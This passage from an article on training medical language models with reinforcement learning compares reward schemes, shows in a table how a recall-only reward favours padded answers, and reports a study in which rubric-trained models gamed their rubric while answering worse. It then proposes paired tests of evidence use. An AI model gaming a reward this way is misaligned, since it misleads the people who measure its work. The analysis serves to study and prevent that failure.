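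Other reward schemes deal with the search for evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a high rank for the true diagnosis and examinations consistent with the diseases under consideration. *MedAction* (2026) compares a reward for overlap with the tests in the reference with a stricter one, which credits a documented test only if the model's leading diagnosis doesn't move further from the truth after the result. The leading diagnosis moved further from the truth after 15.2 percent of tests under the overlap reward, compared with 4.6 percent under the stricter reward. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since the stricter reward directly discourages such moves, but it still suggests that developers should reward how a model uses evidence as well as requests for it.

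### When completeness becomes the target

None of these schemes directly rewards recall of reference steps. Such a reward could be used with group relative policy optimization, the method Fan and colleagues use. The model would write several answers to the same question, and training would make those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The table compares two rewards on the two original answers about the woman with the blood clot and on the padded one. The first rewards recall alone, and the second multiplies recall by the share of statements that fit her record. The second answer has a recall of 75 percent, and 86 percent of its statements fit the record.

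| Answer | Recall | Compared with average | Recall × fit with record | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Second | 0.75 | +0.04 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| Padded | 0.88 | +0.17 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

Rewarding recall alone would give the model the strongest incentive to pad its answers. Multiplying recall by fit with the record gives the second answer the highest score of the three, but the padded answer still scores slightly above average. Removing the incentive to pad would also require penalising true but irrelevant statements.

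Reward hacking means raising a reward while moving away from what it is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared a model's medical answers before and after training on a rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it.

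The judge used in training was strong, and misapplied criteria weren't the main cause. The rubric rewarded completeness and explicit coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual drift and loss of relevance. A list of reference steps also rewards coverage, so training on step recall could fail in the same way even with a perfect judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes replacing the usual rubrics with "protocol-level" ones to reduce this problem in medical models.

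### Tests that learned phrasing would fail

Testing on unseen cases is easiest to arrange, but the cases need to come from a different source, because a model that has learned the usual wording of MedCaseReasoning's exclusions could score well on new cases from the same collection. A stronger test would measure recall on the NEJM cases before and after training, using reference steps written by doctors who did not contribute to the training data.

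Changing the findings tests more directly whether an exclusion depends on the evidence. The study by You and colleagues did this in part, by editing findings that supported a diagnosis. When the model kept that diagnosis, its confidence fell in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, so the models were responding to the evidence and not just recognising the rest of the story. But this analysis leaves out cases where the diagnosis changed, and the edits targeted support for the favoured disease. They didn't test, for example, whether adding a fever would make a model withdraw its rejection of pneumonia.

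A paired score could do this. Evaluators would write two versions of each case, one with a finding that rules a disease out and one with that finding reversed. The model would earn credit only if it rejected the disease in the first version and not in the second. Suppose one model rejects the disease in 90 percent of the original cases but withdraws only 20 percent of those rejections when the finding is reversed. Its paired score is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. A model that rejects the disease in 70 percent of the original cases and withdraws 90 percent of those rejections scores 63 percent, although its ordinary exclusion recall is lower.

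Each case could also have a third version with the finding removed, in which the model should neither confirm nor rule out the disease and should name the missing test.

Researchers could also measure how much of a training gain comes from wording by training two copies of the same model, one on the real traces and the other on traces whose reasons came from different patients with the same complaint. If recall rose equally in both copies, the models would have learned which diseases to mention and how to dismiss them. If only the first copy improved on the paired score, its training would have taught it to use the patient's findings.
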